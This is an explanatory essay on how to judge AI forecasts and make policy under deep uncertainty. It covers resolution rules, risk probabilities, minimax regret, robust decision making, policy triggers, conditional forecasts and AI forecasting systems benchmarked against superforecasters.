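Listeners can ask either side for a date, a probability, a rule for deciding who was right, and a statement of what would change the speaker's mind. The table applies the first three tests to some of the forecasts above and to Khoja's forecast, in *AI and Its Consequences*, about AI completing software tasks that take people at least eight hours.

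| Forecast | Date | Probability | Resolution rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | None |
| Zitron: Meta is dying | None | None | None |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | None, only odds of 10 to 1 | Panel of judges |
| deBoer: a normal economy | February 14, 2029 | None | Economic statistics |
| Caplan and Karnofsky: world output quadruples or halves | End of 2044 | None, only odds of 5 to 1 | Caplan decides |
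| Khoja: eight-hour software tasks | End of March 2027 | 90% | METR's or other public evaluations |

Khoja's forecast is the only one that passes all three tests. METR's time-horizon estimates exceeded eight hours in early 2026, about a year before the deadline. If they had stayed below eight hours through the deadline, Khoja would have had a Brier score of 0.81 and could not have explained away the error.

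A forecast can pass the first three tests and still let the forecaster ignore everything that happens before the deadline. Caplan, for instance, has no need to reconsider before 2044 unless he says what would surprise him sooner. He could name several years of world output growing at about 7% a year, the rate needed for it to quadruple in 20 years. Karnofsky could likewise say how many years of ordinary growth would make him less confident.

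The people arguing about Anthropic's revenue came closer to passing the fourth test. The enthusiast said that annual revenue of $1–3 trillion, with strong growth, would be fairly good evidence of AGI. The skeptic named figures for the end of 2026 and for June 2027 as terms for a bet, but didn't say whether losing would change their mind about AGI.

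## How can people decide when forecasts disagree?

Even when both sides of an argument about AI give a date, a probability and a rule for judging whether the forecast came true, a listener may still not know what to do. Governments have to choose safety rules and research budgets before anyone can score the forecasts, which can differ by a factor of 100. Some researchers think officials should ignore such probabilities, while others think officials can't avoid using them, even if they never write one down.

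### The case against risk probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers making such estimates or companies using them. But a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and the two researchers think nobody can justify any particular estimate.

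Forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for setting premiums. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested looking at animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

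Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no tested theory that lets them do this for AI. Some have estimated the computing power that AGI needs by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

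That leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, but they still disagreed about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show whose judgment to trust, because exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better log score. With the Brier score, each would need about a trillion.

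Forecasts of rare events can be tested when there are many of them. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happens. If her estimates were right, that result had only a 5% chance. A simple count can therefore reveal that she exaggerates long before her average score does. But the count would measure how well she judges dam failures or bank runs, and nobody knows whether that skill extends to AI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of catastrophic risk.

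They wrote that anyone who did use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts'. That advice looks worse now, because the superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the experts to four AI achievements, all of which have since happened.

### What a decision implies

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to one-off events. Metaculus forecasters gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by February 11, 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while commentators still disagreed about whether it would. Those forecasts were useful information about a unique event, though forecasters could learn from many earlier wars and there are no past AI takeovers to learn from.

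Forecasts that use words instead of numbers are also unclear. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases such as "probably", and their answers varied widely. But people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which is close to the chance of rolling a six on a die.

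de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, makes a more basic point, which is that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs 1% of the damage. A government that cares only about expected cost would pay for it if it believed the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, and refuse if it believed the median superforecaster. If the precaution cost 10% of the damage, it would refuse in both cases, and if it cost 0.1%, it would pay in both. The disagreement between the two groups matters only for precautions that cost between 0.38% and 3% of the damage.

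Officials can therefore often decide without settling on a probability, as long as they know which side of the threshold it is on. This stops working if they treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, because then even a one-in-a-billion chance justifies any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

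Forecasters can also admit how little they know by giving a range. An issue brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposes using two numbers, called belief and plausibility, as the ends of the range. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen, the belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. The gap between the numbers shows how much is unknown. But a range may not be enough to make a decision. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance is above 1/2, someone who knows only that the chance is between 1/6 and 4/6 needs another way to choose.

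### Looking for plans that rarely fail

RAND researchers developed robust decision making for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on a model or on probabilities. Analysts who use it look for a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

Analysts start by asking the people in charge which plans they could choose, what they are unsure about and what would count as failure. They then use a computer model to test every plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain factors. They look for conditions that the failures have in common, revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and run the tests again. Usually a few plans remain, each with its own weakness. People discuss probabilities only at this stage, by asking how likely the dangerous conditions would have to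 be for one plan to beat another.

RAND tried this with a water agency in Southern California that didn't know how climate change would affect its supplies. The agency's existing plan did badly mainly when the region became drier, less rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced water imports, all at the same time. The agency could therefore strengthen its plan and watch for those conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast.

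A labor ministry could use the same steps for AI. Suppose it is considering a law that automatically raises unemployment benefits whenever the unemployment rate passes 7%. It tests the law in futures where AI displaces between 1% and 20% of workers over one to ten years. The law might fail when displaced workers give up looking for jobs, because the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The ministry could revise the law to use the share of adults who have jobs, then test it again.

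The results depend on the quality of the model. Water engineers understand how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has a tested model of how AI capability becomes job losses, let alone loss of control. A model also can't reveal a failure that its designers left out. Choosing the range of futures takes judgment too, since no plan works in every future people can imagine.

Scenario planning is a less formal alternative. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend preparing for AGI the same way, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. Calling a scenario plausible is still a rough judgment of probability, but planners can agree on that while disagreeing about whether its chance is 2% or 20%. Harford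 adds that much of the value comes from making experts and decision makers think through the possibilities together, which they would miss if they only received a forecast.

### The regret of waiting and the regret of preparing

Regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the future that occurs. Suppose a government can wait or prepare. Waiting costs 100 if AI progress is fast and nothing if it is slow. Preparing costs c either way. The table uses two made-up values of c.

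| Choice | Cost if fast | Cost if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (c = 10) | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare (c = 10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait (c = 60) | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Prepare (c = 60) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. It favors preparing when c is 10 and waiting when c is 60, and it requires no probabilities.

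Someone who wants to minimize expected cost needs to estimate p, the chance of fast progress. Waiting costs 100p on average and preparing costs c, so preparing is better when p is above c/100. That threshold is 10% if preparing costs 10 and 60% if it costs 60.

In this example, minimax regret switches from preparing to waiting when c reaches 50. Minimizing expected cost with a 50% chance of fast progress would give the same switching point, so using minimax regret amounts to assuming a probability that nobody chose. If c is 30, minimax regret favors preparing even if everyone agrees that the chance of fast progress is only 20%.

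Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the rule's recommendation, which a lobbyist could exploit. When c is 60, the rule favors waiting. Suppose a new option, an emergency halt to AI development, costs 20 if progress is fast and 90 if it is slow. The best cost under fast progress falls from 60 to 20. The largest regrets become 80 for waiting, 60 for preparing and 90 for the halt, so the rule now favors preparing.

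### How much does preparing cost?

Much of the argument about AI policy is about c. Sarma and colleagues describe both sides in a report that language models mostly drafted under human direction and review. People who want to prepare early say that transformative AI in the early 2030s could bring dangerous capabilities without safeguards. They add that if it doesn't arrive until 2050, the government will only have trained experts and built ways to test AI systems sooner than necessary, and both would be useful anyway.

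Their opponents say this leaves out costs that are hard to see. Compliance rules favor large companies over startups, and barriers to open models concentrate power in a few companies. Rules can also hamper the use of AI for defense and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries this prevents. The opponents also argue that if a possible catastrophe is enough to justify one precaution, it can justify the next, with no obvious place to stop.

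Each argument can be right for some policies. Hiring people who can evaluate AI is closer to c = 10, and banning open models may be closer to c = 60. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, and saying openly which other measures make sense only if it arrives soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should help in that case too. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Testing a policy only against negligible risk is like reading only the "slow" columns of the regret table, where waiting always looks best.

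### Triggers and slow institutions

Governments can also delay the expensive part of a policy until they see warning signs. Sarma and colleagues call for explicit, observable triggers. They suggest, for example, that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should start when a model can do something dangerous, even if nobody has released it, while support for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs.

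Suppose preparing costs 60, and the government can pay 10 now to monitor AI and keep a plan ready, then prepare only if it sees signs of fast progress. If the signs appear in time, the total is 70 when progress is fast and 10 when it is slow. The largest regret is 10, far less than for waiting or preparing at once.

But if the warning arrives too late, the government pays 110. Compared with waiting, the plan costs an extra 10 in every future and saves 40 when progress is fast and the warning is timely. Its expected cost is lower than that of waiting only if the chance of both is above 25%. Someone who gives fast progress a 40% chance would need to be more than 62.5% sure of a timely warning.

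The warning may well come too late to act on. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal to a law in force. In three years, a time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about a thousandfold. AI companies also hold the most useful evidence about automated AI research, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR found there. Even the AI Futures Project, which specializes in this subject, misjudged how much AI would be speeding up AI research just three months later.

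Governments could save time by making their response automatic when AI crosses a set threshold, but Sarma and colleagues warn against such "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and nearly maxed out difficult benchmarks, yet no single milestone has brought a dramatic change in policy. People struggle to choose the right threshold in advance, and when AI crosses it, they argue about what that means. A company can also drop a measure, as OpenAI did with its risk category for persuasion.

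A compromise would be to agree on the response in advance but require a quick review before using it. Legislators could approve funding for displaced workers now, name the official who can release it, and give that official 30 days to decide once employment falls by a set amount. That would shorten the delay without releasing the money automatically because of one faulty number. Sarma and colleagues note that building the capacity for such programs takes years, so it has to start before the job losses do. They accept that many preparations wouldn't be ready on the shortest timelines, and they see this as a reason to start now with whatever can be done fastest.

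### If we do this, what happens?

Officials can compare policies using conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, an official could ask how likely a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is by 2030 if companies must let outsiders test their models before release, and how likely it is if they don't have to. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 doesn't show whether such a law would help.

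Estimates of extinction risk from AI usually include an unstated guess about how hard people will try to prevent it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that asteroid risk has a clear baseline, which is the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies already make their systems more controllable to sell them. If a forecaster gives a low estimate, such as 3%, because she expects strong safety laws, it would be a mistake to cite her estimate as a reason not to pass them.

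Conditional forecasts can mislead too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that they show what tends to happen *alongside* a policy, which can differ from what the policy causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of alarming AI incidents next year. Governments pass a strict law 80% of the time if the incidents happen and 20% of the time if they don't. The law reduces the chance of a later disaster in both cases:

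| | Chance of disaster with the law | Chance of disaster without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming incidents | 10% | 15% |
| No alarming incidents | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 8.2% | 4.6% |

The bottom row makes the law look harmful because governments mostly pass it when the danger is already high. Forecasters can correct for this by asking about each row separately, but ten such yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 combinations. Few people would forecast them all, but an AI system could do so with little effort.

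Conditional questions can also help people decide which news is worth waiting for. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers should be especially informative about AI risk. Suppose an official puts a risk at 5% and would act if it were above 10%. An event with a 20% chance would make a good trigger for action if it would raise her estimate to 17% by happening and lower it to 2% by not happening. An event that could only move her estimate to 4% or 6% wouldn't affect her decision.

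### Can AI make the forecasts?

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. By October, the best systems scored 68.8 on the index that Harford describes, compared with 68.9 for a typical superforecaster.

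Superforecasters had expected this to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey published in February 2026 in which their median date for AI to beat the benchmark was 2028. By July, AI systems had only matched superforecasters, so that forecast could still prove right, but the systems were much closer than the date suggests.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, though they normally work in teams and revise often. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions concern prices, weather or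 sports, where more data matters more than judgment.

Metaculus gives its professional forecasters and the AI systems the same live questions, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best AI team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The four best individual forecasters were still human. The professionals' large lead, which Good Judgment had cited as evidence for its side, has almost disappeared.

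Its concern about copying is harder to dismiss. Some ForecastBench questions include a prediction-market price, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, so the best humans didn't clearly add anything to the market either.

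Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market but no better, partly because it relied on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. But at 92%, the market's Brier score for that decision would be only 0.0064 worse than theirs, which is little evidence of who has better judgment.

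A forecasting system that relies on good prices and base rates may be little help with AI policy, because the hardest questions have neither. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. No such document exists for the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI. He expects AI forecasters to also help by explaining what would make an outcome more or less likely, which decision makers usually need more than a single probability.

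AI systems, like people, seem to find it hard to forecast AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out the day after he published this. The agreement between human and AI forecasters was weak evidence that the forecast was right, since both may have relied on the same history of slow progress.

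It is also uncertain how well AI systems can make conditional forecasts. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told him that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes. Nobody can replay the real world this way, so even if a system does well in the game, people will need to see how it does on a series of real policy decisions before they can trust it.
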